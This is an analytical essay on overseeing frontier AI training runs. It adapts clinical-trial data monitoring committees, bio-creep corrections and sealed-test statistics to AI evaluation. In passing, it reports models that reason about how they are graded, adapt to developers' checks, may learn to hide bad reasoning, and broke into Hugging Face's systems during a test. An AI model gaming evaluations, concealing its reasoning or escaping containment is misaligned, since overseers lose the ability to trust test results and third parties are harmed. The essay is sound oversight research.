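Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) covers alignment stress tests in unusual and extreme scenarios. According to Apollo, Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and several OpenAI publications acknowledge that models reason about how their training tasks will be graded, and that they appear to do so more as training proceeds. A model that does this is more likely to adapt to whatever the developer checks.

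### Bio-creep

Small errors can also build up when a developer compares each new version only with the one before it. Medical researchers call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, treatment can slowly get worse even though every drug passed.

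Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same risk in diagnostic software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update their algorithms under a protocol agreed in advance, without a new review of each change. In the simulations, a version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it identifies) was more than five points below its predecessor's, and at least one of them was higher.

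The study compared six policies. "Blind" approves every update, and "Fixed" never approves any. "Reset" compares each update with the latest approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the first. The other two policies, BAC and BABR, have error guarantees and compare each update with every version approved so far. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any stretch of 15 updates. BABR allows more errors after it confirms a real improvement.

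The table gives the specificity of the approved software in three of the simulations.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse (final) | Updates alternate between better and worse (final) | Updates improve quickly (average over time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Eventually useless | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
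| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. Reset approved about nine such updates, and the software lost about seven points on both measures. Reset did best in the second simulation, where Baseline accepted a long run of progressively worse versions because they were still better than a weak starting point. The policies with guarantees avoided both failures but took longer to adopt good updates.

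The guarantees hold only while the relative merits of the versions stay roughly constant. In a simulation where they kept changing, BAC ended with a specificity of 63%, compared with 77% for leaving the first version in place. Feng and colleagues also concluded that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts might do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

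Developers of frontier models face the same choice when they decide which older model to use as the reference. The least resource-intensive assessment that the Frontier Model Forum describes compares a new model with one already judged safe. Suppose a developer skips further tests whenever a new model is at most three percentage points more capable than the last released one. Starting from a true rate of 10%, four such releases could bring the rate to 22%, over the 20% threshold, without any full test. Anthropic's 2024 policy avoided this by comparing each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment.

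### Fresh questions, short answers and sealed tests

The most reliable remedy, though it takes work, is to write new questions for every test. Developers can then adjust training in any way in response to earlier results, because the model cannot have adapted to questions that nobody has used yet.

A cheaper option is to reuse the questions and limit what the developer learns from them. If the developer hears only "passed" or "failed", there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers after k tests, each leading to at most one model for the next test. A correction that allows for all these models is valid however the developer reacts. For ten tests, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible models, so the significance threshold for each test is 5% ÷ 1,023, or about 0.005%.

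The table applies this to the running example. Each plan keeps the chance of any false clearance at or below 5%, even for a model that stays at the threshold.

| Plan | Successes allowed for clearance, out of 200 | Chance of clearing a 10% model at one look | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 30 | 99% | 200 |
| Ten looks, fresh tasks | 25 | 90% | 2,000 |
| Ten looks, same tasks, pass-or-fail answers only | 19 | 47% | 200 |

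With reused tasks, a model at half the threshold fails more often than it passes. The correction is this strict because it protects against a developer that uses every result to game the test. Feng and colleagues (2022) recover some of the statistical power that the correction loses. After an approval, one of their methods passes that test's share of the error budget on to later tests. Another asks the developer to describe its planned updates in advance, so that the correction can use their similarity to the actual updates. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, the plain correction led to two approved updates on average, and the best of their methods led to 5.5.

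Dwork and colleagues propose a way to reuse a test set for many more questions. The developer works freely on one set of data but can use a second only through an algorithm. To check whether a result holds up, the algorithm compares the two sets. If they agree, it confirms only that. If they disagree, it returns a number with random noise added. The developer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal a disagreement, but needs new data once the disagreements reach a fixed limit.

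According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), efficient methods for answering arbitrary questions of this kind need a test set whose size grows with about the square root of the number of questions. Four times as many questions take about twice the data, much less than four fresh test sets would. But the starting amount can be very large, and the 2022 paper calls it prohibitive for many applications, so two hundred hacking tasks are probably far too few.

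One change nostalgebraist wanted was a sealed set of tests that Anthropic would run only once, on the final checkpoint. As nostalgebraist acknowledged, this becomes difficult if the model fails, because the developer will try to fix the problem, and the sealed test will then have guided training like any other. A developer could prepare several sealed sets and open a new one after each failure, as long as it also divides its error budget among them. It could also use the sealed tests to guide training much less often than the everyday ones.

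The developer cannot use a held-back test to improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the essay on misalignment detectors, argues for holding back some signals and training on others. What a developer leaves out of training determines how well it can measure alignment later. None of these remedies helps if the model recognises tests in general and behaves differently in them, because it will recognise fresh tests too.

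### Recording every intervention

Statistical corrections require a count of the tests and changes made before the final result, and outsiders rarely have one. Apollo has proposed a way to get this count as part of a "training-run assessment", in which assessors would examine how a developer arrived at its final model. They would start by testing intermediate checkpoints and, with more access, inspect the training data. In a third part, the process review, the developer would share a record of its decisions during the run.

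Each entry would describe an intervention and what prompted it, such as an unstable training run, a failed test or something alarming in the model's written reasoning. The developer might respond by branching off from an earlier checkpoint, adding training examples or repairing a faulty training task. Apollo is concerned that each response can be reasonable while the whole series amounts to optimising the model against the developer's own checks. For instance, if a developer adds examples of more acceptable reasoning whenever it sees bad reasoning, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide bad reasoning.

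Apollo expects process reviews to be easier to arrange than data inspections because a developer could remove sensitive details from the log. It also plans to carry out training-run assessments itself, so it stands to benefit if they become standard. Its main reservation is that nobody yet knows how much of this pressure is acceptable, and it hopes for a simple measure for comparing companies.

Counting failed attempts would be a useful start, because a pass on the first attempt can mean something very different from a pass after ten failures. The count has to include small, informal tests as well as official ones, and assessors would have to rely on the developer's log for it. They would also need to know how similar the successive fixes were, because a pass keeps its full value after ten unrelated attempts but not after ten variations on one idea.

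## What a data monitoring committee does in a clinical trial

Outsiders who review a training run see only what the developer recorded and agrees to share. Many clinical trials work the other way round. While the trial is running, the company or agency that pays for it, called the sponsor, does not see how the treatment groups compare, and neither do the doctors treating the patients. An independent group, the data monitoring committee, sees the full results and recommends whether the trial should continue. (Some trials call it a data and safety monitoring board.)

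A data monitoring committee is a response to two conflicting demands. Somebody has to look at the results early, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a treatment that is killing them. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, imagines a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other, a difference that must have been obvious long before the end. But if the people running a trial know the interim results, they may run it differently, and then nobody can be sure what the final result means.

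### How the committees began

According to Ellenberg, the investigators, the funder or a steering committee usually monitored early randomised trials. They had no accepted numerical criteria for doing so, and many people knew the results as they came in. Investigators often stopped a trial as soon as a difference became nominally significant.

Some trials have had monitoring committees since the early 1960s, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). Later literature still cites the Greenberg Report of 1967, which advised the US National Advisory Heart Council on how to organise and review trials run jointly by several centres. Drug companies adopted committees widely in the 1990s, as statisticians developed better methods for interim analysis.

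US regulations require a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give informed consent. FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants are at risk of death or serious illness. It is less sure about short trials, because they may enrol and treat everyone before a committee could meet and make a difference. For these, it suggests planned pauses, for example before each dose increase, or a single independent monitor who can respond quickly.

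### The charter and the members

Before the trial begins, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter, a written set of procedures that covers the committee's purpose, its meeting schedule, the data it will see, who may attend each part of a meeting and the statistical plan for interim analyses. FDA wants the charter in place before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols, so that nobody can suspect the committee of changing the procedures to suit the results.

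The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually appoints the members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician who knows how to analyse accumulating data. A trial with unusually high risks may add an ethicist. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025), a US body that publishes advice on running trials, also mentions patient advocates in its recommendations.

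Apart from their fees, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also treats strong opinions about the treatment as a conflict of interest. These rules are hard to apply strictly, because the scientists who know a field best have usually worked with the companies in it. CTTI accepts minor connections if the member discloses them, such as serving several years earlier on a committee for another of the sponsor's products. It asks members to report new connections at every meeting.

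Vioxx was a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because it harmed the heart. The chair of the data monitoring committee for one important Vioxx trial turned out to have had substantial financial ties to the manufacturer. Ellenberg notes that nobody can prove whether those ties affected his judgement, but they made many people doubt that he had examined the safety data rigorously.

### Open and closed sessions

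Before each meeting, an independent statistician receives the accumulated data and prepares a report comparing the treatment groups. This person presents the analysis but has no vote, and is separate from the statistician on the committee. Another group, which does not know who received which treatment, decides whether each reported event counts as, for example, a heart attack.

The meeting has two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the trial's leaders join the committee to discuss recruitment, dropouts and data quality, using figures that combine all the treatment groups. In the closed session, the members and the independent statistician meet alone to examine benefits and harms in each group. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) reports that an expert panel preferred to start with the closed session, because this shows that the committee controls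 its own agenda. The panel also preferred that members discuss an issue until they agree, rather than hold a formal vote.

Under CTTI's recommendations, the committee may ask for extra analyses or call an extra meeting without telling the sponsor, because a sponsor who knew of the request could infer that something had worried the members.

The committee then advises the sponsor to continue the trial, change it, suspend enrolment or stop. It usually advises continuing, and its report may be a single sentence saying so. If it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data the sponsor needs to decide.

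The sponsor makes the decision. If the sponsor and the committee cannot resolve a disagreement, CTTI says the sponsor should send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and to the ethics boards that approved the trial, which can then act on their own judgement. The committee's influence therefore depends partly on the sponsor knowing that others will read the committee's advice. Sponsors sometimes overrule a committee. Parving, Brenner and colleagues (2012), in *Cardiorenal End Points in a Trial of Aliskiren for Type 2 Diabetes*, mention a sponsor that ended a trial of a blood-pressure drug in elderly patients against the committee's advice.

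### Why sponsors and investigators do not see the results

Interim results can change how doctors and patients behave. If doctors learn that a new drug seems to be ahead, they may stop enrolling patients because some would be assigned to the comparison group. Patients may stop taking their assigned treatment or leave the trial. Early results are also unstable, so people may react to a difference that would have disappeared with more data. Fleming and colleagues cite a trial of a weight-loss drug, naltrexone–bupropion, in which a leak spread misleading early results so widely that the investigators could not complete the trial.

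A sponsor that knows the results also cannot change the trial's design without raising suspicion. Ellenberg describes a heart-failure trial whose sponsor learns from another study that a related drug improves survival. The sponsor might reasonably want to make survival the main outcome of its own trial. If it has already seen that its drug is ahead on survival, the change will look like picking the outcome that worked, and the sponsor will have no way to show otherwise. A sponsor that has not seen the results can make the change freely.

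For the same reason, FDA and CTTI say that the committee should not redesign a trial after seeing the comparison. The committee can recommend that the sponsor make a change the protocol already provides for, such as dropping one of several doses.

### Stopping for benefit, harm or futility

*Decisions About Early Termination* (Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues) gives three reasons for ending a trial early: the treatment clearly works, it does more harm than good, or the trial is unlikely to answer its question (futility). To judge benefit, committees normally use cut-offs like those of Pocock or O'Brien and Fleming. To judge futility, they often calculate conditional power, the chance that the trial would find a benefit if it continued, given the results so far.

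Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Suppose a trial with five looks uses the O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs for benefit and Pocock's for harm. At the second look, the cut-off is 3.23 for benefit and 2.41 for harm, so a z-score of 2.8 would be enough to stop the trial if it pointed toward harm but not if it pointed toward benefit. If the drug had no effect, the chance of a false alarm about harm over the five looks would be about 2.5%.

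A claim of benefit needs stronger evidence than a decision to stop for harm, because it may lead doctors to give the drug to millions of people. The committee can stop a trial for harm once the evidence no longer justifies giving the drug to the next patient. The drawback is that some useful drugs will look harmful by chance and never reach patients.

There are exceptions. If a drug seems to prevent deaths but may also cause strokes, the FDA says it can be right to continue the trial until the evidence about strokes is more precise. Committees may also want strong proof of harm when doctors already prescribe the drug outside the trial, because a doubtful result might not persuade those doctors to stop prescribing it.

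### Why boundaries are guidelines

A boundary usually covers one outcome, but a committee has to weigh all of them. The results may cross the boundary for benefit just as an unexpected side effect appears. The committee also has to consider whether the data are complete and whether another trial has reported something relevant. Ellenberg thinks a committee should nevertheless follow the criteria it agreed to unless it has reason to question the balance of benefit and risk. If members ignore a boundary only because they doubt the effect is as large as it looks, they should have asked for a stricter one at the start.

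Continuing a trial after a result crosses a boundary for benefit does not increase false positives, provided the sponsor can then claim a benefit only if a later analysis also crosses its boundary. Some designs loosen the cut-offs for benefit on the assumption that the committee will stop the trial at a futility limit. If the committee continues past that limit, the false-positive rate can rise above the planned level. CTTI's outline for a charter includes a statement of whether the limits are binding.

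### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, which were associated with a higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, prevented sudden death. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) sponsored it. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and expected a benefit, so they designed a one-sided test at the 5% level.

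In *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, DeMets and Friedman describe how the monitoring board tightened the significance level of the test for benefit to 2.5% before enrolment began. The board also added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because it did not want to be bound by it. It used a spending function for both boundaries and measured the trial's progress by the number of sudden deaths.

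The table gives the number of sudden deaths at each review. The z-scores are approximate. Each is the difference in deaths between the two groups divided by the square root of total deaths, which assumes groups of equal size.

| Review | Deaths on drug | Deaths on placebo | Approximate z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as reported at the time | 19 | 3 | 3.4 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | 2.1 |
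| April 1989, encainide and flecainide only | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |
| April 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment | 12 | 3 | 2.3 |
| July 1991, moricizine, first two weeks of treatment | 15 | 3 | 2.8 |

When the board met in September 1988, it had chosen to see the groups only as "Drug X" and "Drug Y". It knew that 19 patients had died in one group and three in the other, but not which group was which. Only about 5% of the expected deaths had occurred, so the board made no recommendation, kept the groups coded and planned to meet again in six months.

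The figures had crossed the boundary for harm. But clinics had been slow to report deaths, and the late reports added seven deaths to the placebo group and only three to the drug group. With those deaths included, the difference would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have been right about the drugs, but it would have had to defend its decision as the evidence weakened.

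By late January 1989, the trial's coordinating centre had seen the difference between the groups become more extreme. The board learned which group was which in a conference call on 2 March, and asked for checks of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths. In April the new data confirmed the trend, and the combined results for the three drugs had crossed the advisory boundary when about 15% of the expected deaths had occurred. An O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have required a z-score above 5 at that stage, so CAST's boundary was evidently much less strict early on.

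The board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. It kept moricizine in the trial because few patients had received it and the early results slightly favoured it. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two stopped drugs died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Testing of moricizine continued in a second trial, which the board had recommended redesigning. In the first trial, all patients had taken an active drug during an initial period, so nobody could tell whether the first doses were dangerous. The second trial gave half of the patients a placebo for the first two weeks. By April 1991, 12 patients on moricizine and three on placebo had died. The difference had not crossed the boundary, and the chance of showing a benefit in the main part of the trial was under 30%. The board let the trial continue but shortened the wait for its next meeting to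 three months. By July, three more patients had died, all on moricizine. The board recommended stopping because the difference was now significant after adjustment for repeated looks (p = 0.02) and the chance of showing a benefit was under 10%.

The board redesigned the trial after seeing its results, which is advised against today. Without the redesign, though, the danger of the first two weeks would probably have gone undetected.

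### ALTITUDE

ALTITUDE tested whether aliskiren, a blood-pressure drug made by Novartis, prevented heart and kidney complications in people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking a similar drug. Parving and colleagues analysed 8,561 patients. The investigators planned to continue until 1,620 patients had died or had a complication, which would give a 90% chance of detecting a 15% reduction in risk. They scheduled two interim analyses with O'Brien–Fleming-type cut-offs, and the committee met twice a year to review safety.

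In December 2011, after 69% of the planned events had occurred, the committee saw the results of the second interim analysis. *Early termination of aliskiren study due to adverse events* (2012), a notice from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority, gives the figures.

| Outcome | Aliskiren | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome (heart or kidney complication, or related death) | 581 of 4,283 | 542 of 4,296 |
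| Stroke | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Serious kidney problems | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| High blood potassium | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| Low blood pressure | 18.4% | 14.6% |

The p-value of 17% on the main outcome corresponds to a z-score of about 1.4 in the direction of harm. The cut-off at that look, calculated from the spending function, was about 2.5. The results had not crossed any boundary, but the committee recommended stopping the drug because a benefit was no longer plausible and side effects were more common.

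By a rough count, aliskiren would have needed about 80 fewer events than placebo to show a significant benefit after 1,620 events, and it already had 39 more. The remaining 497 events would have had to split into about 188 on aliskiren and 309 on placebo. Even if aliskiren had reduced the risk by 15% from then on, the expected split was about 228 to 269, and the difference between the groups has a standard deviation of about 22. HSA reports that the chance of still showing a benefit was under one in 10,000.

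Neither the plan nor the charter had included a futility analysis, but the committee's statistician did one anyway. If the committee had followed its written rules exactly, it would have let the trial continue, with thousands of patients taking a drug that had almost no chance of proving useful.

Novartis accepted the recommendation and stopped supplying the drug immediately. While closing the trial, the investigators identified another 392 patients with a main-outcome event. The overall result barely changed, but the apparent increase in strokes shrank from 34% to 22% and was no longer statistically significant. The decision to stop was still justified because it did not depend on strokes alone.

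### Overstated benefits

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the results look unusually good. According to Ellenberg, Bassler and colleagues found larger effects in trials that stopped early than in trials of the same treatments that did not.

About 12% of trials with five looks, O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs and about 90% power stop at the second look. To cross the cut-off there, the observed effect has to be at least 58% larger than the true one. Among the trials that cross it, the average excess is about 80%. At the third look, the observed effect has to be at least 5% larger than the true one.

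Trials that continue past the second look have an observed effect at that point about 11% smaller than the true one. Stopped trials therefore show twice the effect of the others at that look, although the average over all the trials equals the true effect. This supports the defenders of early stopping, who told critics that the overall bias is small and that statisticians can correct for it. But a doctor who reads only about a trial that stopped at the second look will still expect too much from the drug.

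Ellenberg adds that defenders of early stopping question whether it is ethical to continue a trial of a proven life-saving treatment just to measure its effect more precisely. Critics reply that small trials are less reliable and may not persuade doctors to change their practice. Stopping early for harm can likewise exaggerate the harm, as the stroke figures in ALTITUDE suggest.

### Current guidance and unsettled questions

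FDA's 2024 draft guidance would replace the 2006 version. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency revised it because committees now monitor many trials outside their original focus on serious disease. A trade association for device makers objected that the draft seemed to be written mainly for drugs. The revision appears to be unfinished. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes the draft as neither final nor in effect, and FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents*, which covers the agency's biologics centre, lists no final version for May to August 2026. Even when final, FDA guidance is only a recommendation. CTTI's page is dated March 2025, but its bibliography contains nothing newer than 2016, so much of its advice may be older than the date suggests.

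Experts still disagree about how independent a committee has to be, especially when the sponsor is a government agency. In CAST, NHLBI staff saw the results by treatment group on 13 February 1989, more than two weeks before the board did. Ellenberg writes that in a later NHLBI trial, the Women's Health Initiative, agency staff attended the confidential sessions, refused to let the committee meet without them and at times pressed it over its recommendations. Some members of such committees depend on the government for research grants, so they may hesitate to insist on meeting alone. NHLBI has since allowed sessions without its staff. Fleming and colleagues say experts still debate whether agency staff should attend closed sessions at all, since staff who designed and funded a trial have a stake in the result even if they have no financial interest in it.

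Some critics want a public body to choose the committee members for industry trials. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every trial, and suggests that ethics boards or the FDA could review the sponsor's choices instead.

The statistician's role is also in dispute. Traditionally, the trial's main statistician prepared the interim analysis, so someone who helped to design changes to the trial knew the interim results. Most industry trials now use a separate statistician, who may understand the trial less well and explain it less clearly to the committee. Another option is for the main statistician to prepare the analysis, with a second one brought in only if the sponsor wants to change the design. A separate statistician can also have a conflict of interest if their employer manages the trial, because a report that leads the committee to stop the trial also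 ends the employer's contract.

Fleming and colleagues' panel rejected the practice of showing committees only coded groups, the arrangement CAST's board chose. It considered the practice potentially dangerous for patients, because a committee cannot weigh harm against benefit without knowing which group received the drug. The panel also worried about long, legalistic charters that limit the number of meetings or let the committee see only safety data. A sponsor can use such a charter to weaken a committee without overruling it. In one unpublished survey the panel cites, only 8% of committee members said they had received training for the role. Drug and device companies helped fund the panel's meeting through registration fees.

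## Whether the committee model fits frontier AI training

Data monitoring committees depend on features of clinical trials that doctors rarely have to spell out. Anyone who wants such a committee to watch over a training run assumes that five things are also true there:

1. Somebody with no stake in continuing has to read the interim results.
2. The developer can fix a protocol in advance.
3. The interim data all bear on one stable question.
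4. A committee can meet fast enough to make a difference.
5. The developer will follow the committee's advice.

Frontier AI training needs a disinterested person to read the test results, much as a clinical trial does. The committee model also depends on the question staying the same at every look, which it does not in AI training because the AI model changes between looks. The other three premises could hold, but only if developers or governments change how they oversee training.

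### A reader with no stake in continuing

A developer's staff have strong reasons to finish a run that they spent months preparing. Bova and colleagues warn that people under deadline pressure explain away early alarms, and this applies to the staff as much as to anyone. But the staff also know far more during a run than a drug company does during a trial. Clinical Leader (2024) quotes FDA's draft guidance that even the steering committee leading a trial "should always be blinded to outcomes by study arm". A training run has no study arms to blind, and its engineers need to watch the scores to fix problems.

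Some blinding is still possible. Whether a model's laboratory advice would help a novice is a matter of judgement, and trials leave such judgements to people who don't know which treatment the patient received. Graders could likewise receive unlabelled answers from the new checkpoint mixed with those of an older, cleared model, which would serve as the control arm. With 200 answers from each, a one-sided 5% test would detect a rise in the success rate from 15% to 25% about 80% of the time. The test would measure only the difference between the two models, so the developer would still have to compare the new model's own score with the threshold. Studies that give some novices the model's help and others none have a proper control group, but they are too slow to repeat at every checkpoint.

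A committee could also review the detailed test results and tell the training team only whether a checkpoint passed or failed. The engineers would then have much less information they could use to fit the model to the tests. They would also have much less to help them fix a failure, which is probably why no developer works this way.

AI companies currently choose their own outside reviewers, which experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* see as a threat to independence. Drug companies also appoint the committees that monitor their trials, so this alone doesn't rule out the committee model. The greater weakness is that evaluators depend on the companies' continued goodwill. According to its *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it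 access and free use of their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through, for any reason. A drug company that dismissed its committee in the middle of a trial would have to explain the decision to regulators.

### A protocol fixed in advance

Developers already publish something like a protocol in their safety frameworks, but they can rewrite it at any time without outside approval. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy by then contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023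 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The company had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its version history, but not in the history's main text.

Trial sponsors amend protocols too, but a regulator and an ethics board hold the earlier version, and the sponsor hasn't seen the results when it makes the change. An AI developer could get part of this protection by filing its test plan with an outside body before the run starts.

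The plan would also have to cover restarting. Under OpenAI's framework, the company halts development when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI therefore waits until after the alarm to write the condition for resuming, when it knows what it can deliver and how much the delay is hurting. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the related problem that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy. A committee would need to know which document it was enforcing.

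A test can also become too easy for a model. The number of deaths in a heart trial remains informative however long the trial lasts, but once a model solves every task in a test, as Astra did on ExploitBench, later checkpoints cannot score any higher. A charter could name a replacement test beforehand, such as a sealed, harder set with its own cut-off, to be used at the next look after a checkpoint solves more than 80% of the tasks. Neither an AI charter nor a trial charter can list a danger that nobody has thought of, but a committee can act on grounds outside its charter. ALTITUDE's committee was right to stop the trial on a calculation that its charter had never mentioned.

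### One stable question

ALTITUDE's committee could calculate how its trial was likely to end because later patients would take the same drug as earlier ones. A committee that has seen seven checkpoints cannot make the same calculation for the eighth, because it will be a different model. Its position is closer to that of a committee reviewing ten small trials one after another, each of a different but related drug.

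The committee can still ask at each checkpoint whether the model is above the threshold, but it would need separate tests or a change-detection rule instead of trial cut-offs. It also couldn't use futility analysis, which is often the most useful thing a trial committee does, because a run of low scores doesn't justify ending the tests early.

Capability scores are also a less direct measure of harm than the data in a clinical trial. CAST's board counted sudden deaths, which the trial was meant to prevent, whereas a capability score records what a model did in a test set-up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that moving from a single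 model to systems of several interacting agents introduces many more sources of variance. If a score crossed or missed a boundary by two successes in 200, the committee would have to consider that the error from the test set-up might be far larger.

### Meetings in days, not months

CAST's board waited three months between meetings even when it was worried. A 60-day training run with ten looks would have one every six days. Under the EU Code of Practice, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. That is 28 calendar days, so four more looks would come due before the committee had full results from the first.

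Outside testers seldom get that long even before a release. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch in August 2025, the longest documented period miclchen found among recent models. METR shared its preliminary results six days before the launch.

Insiders can move faster than an outside committee. OpenAI relied on evidence from the previous few days when it decided that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, included a fast-track process for emergencies. An outside committee could approach that speed if its members were on call and already had access, which would mean paying a few specialists for much of their time rather than relying on professors who fly in twice a year.

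Trials also leave emergencies to doctors, who stop the drug at once if a patient collapses. The committee later looks for a pattern across patients. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts similarly covers emergencies. A committee would be more useful reviewing how many alerts there were, how many the staff dismissed, and whether the capability scores are rising faster than the test plan assumed.

### Advice that the developer follows

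A drug company that rejects its committee's advice must answer to regulators and ethics boards. American AI developers face no such oversight of decisions made during a training run. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but NPR reported that the steps are voluntary. Courts can act after the fact. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Such a lawsuit may make the next developer more careful, but it comes too late to pause the run in question.

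Competition makes it harder for AI developers to follow a committee's advice to stop. When a drug company ends a trial, its competitors' trials don't become more dangerous, but AI developers argue that stopping might hand the lead to somebody less careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He does want companies to slow down, and proposes legislation with five elements, including independent testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits on AI systems that improve AI.

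A committee cannot weigh the argument about rivals using interim test data, so its charter should restrict it to evidence about the model and leave competition to the company's board. If the board then continues training for competitive reasons, it has to say so, and outsiders can judge that reason separately from the test results. Otherwise, the committee can end up treating a doubtful score as not conclusive enough to stop training because a competitor has just released something.

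### People who never enrolled

Participants in a clinical trial agree to its risks after an ethics board has approved the trial and someone has explained the risks to them, but Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

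How much evidence a committee should wait for depends partly on whether the people at risk have consented and could benefit. CAST's board waited six months for more data after its first alarming figures, which was defensible because a benefit was still possible and the patients had consented to the uncertainty. Bystanders to a training run have not consented, and most of them gain nothing directly if it continues. A committee acting for them should presume danger and require the developer to provide evidence of safety before each clearance.

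Halting a training run also does less than ending a clinical trial. Patients stop taking the drug when a trial ends, but a halted run leaves its checkpoints on the developer's servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable security threat because somebody might steal them. A recommendation to stop would therefore have to cover who can use the saved copies, how the company protects them, and sometimes whether it should keep them.

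### A committee adapted to training

Several parts of the trial model still apply despite these differences. CTTI recommends that the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports have access to all accumulating data from the start of the trial. In training, an independent analyst would have direct access to the evaluation logs, without waiting for the developer to choose what to send. The charter would fix the cut-offs, the reserve tests and the conditions for restarting. Training leads would attend an open session to explain what they had changed since the last look, and the committee would then meet without them.

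If the committee met only when a second test confirmed an alarm, the retest rule from the running example would send it few false alarms. If the model sat exactly at the 20% threshold for all ten looks, the analyst would order a retest about once every two runs, and a false alarm would reach the committee in about one run in 20. Members could reasonably agree to drop other work for a meeting that rare.

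The developer would keep the final decision, as a sponsor does. If it rejected the advice, it would have to send its written reasons and the committee's recommendation to a government body that could act. Without that report to government, the committee would cost a lot and provide only a second opinion.

### Proposals and existing arrangements

A limited web search found no published proposal for a data monitoring committee to review an AI training run, and no criticism of the idea. The closest match was the online essay *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials. It contrasts the two industries and discusses more rigorous assessments of AI models inspired by trial frameworks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic explained its own scheme for outside evaluators by comparing them to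 the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admitted that the parallel was imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority with legal powers over the bank.

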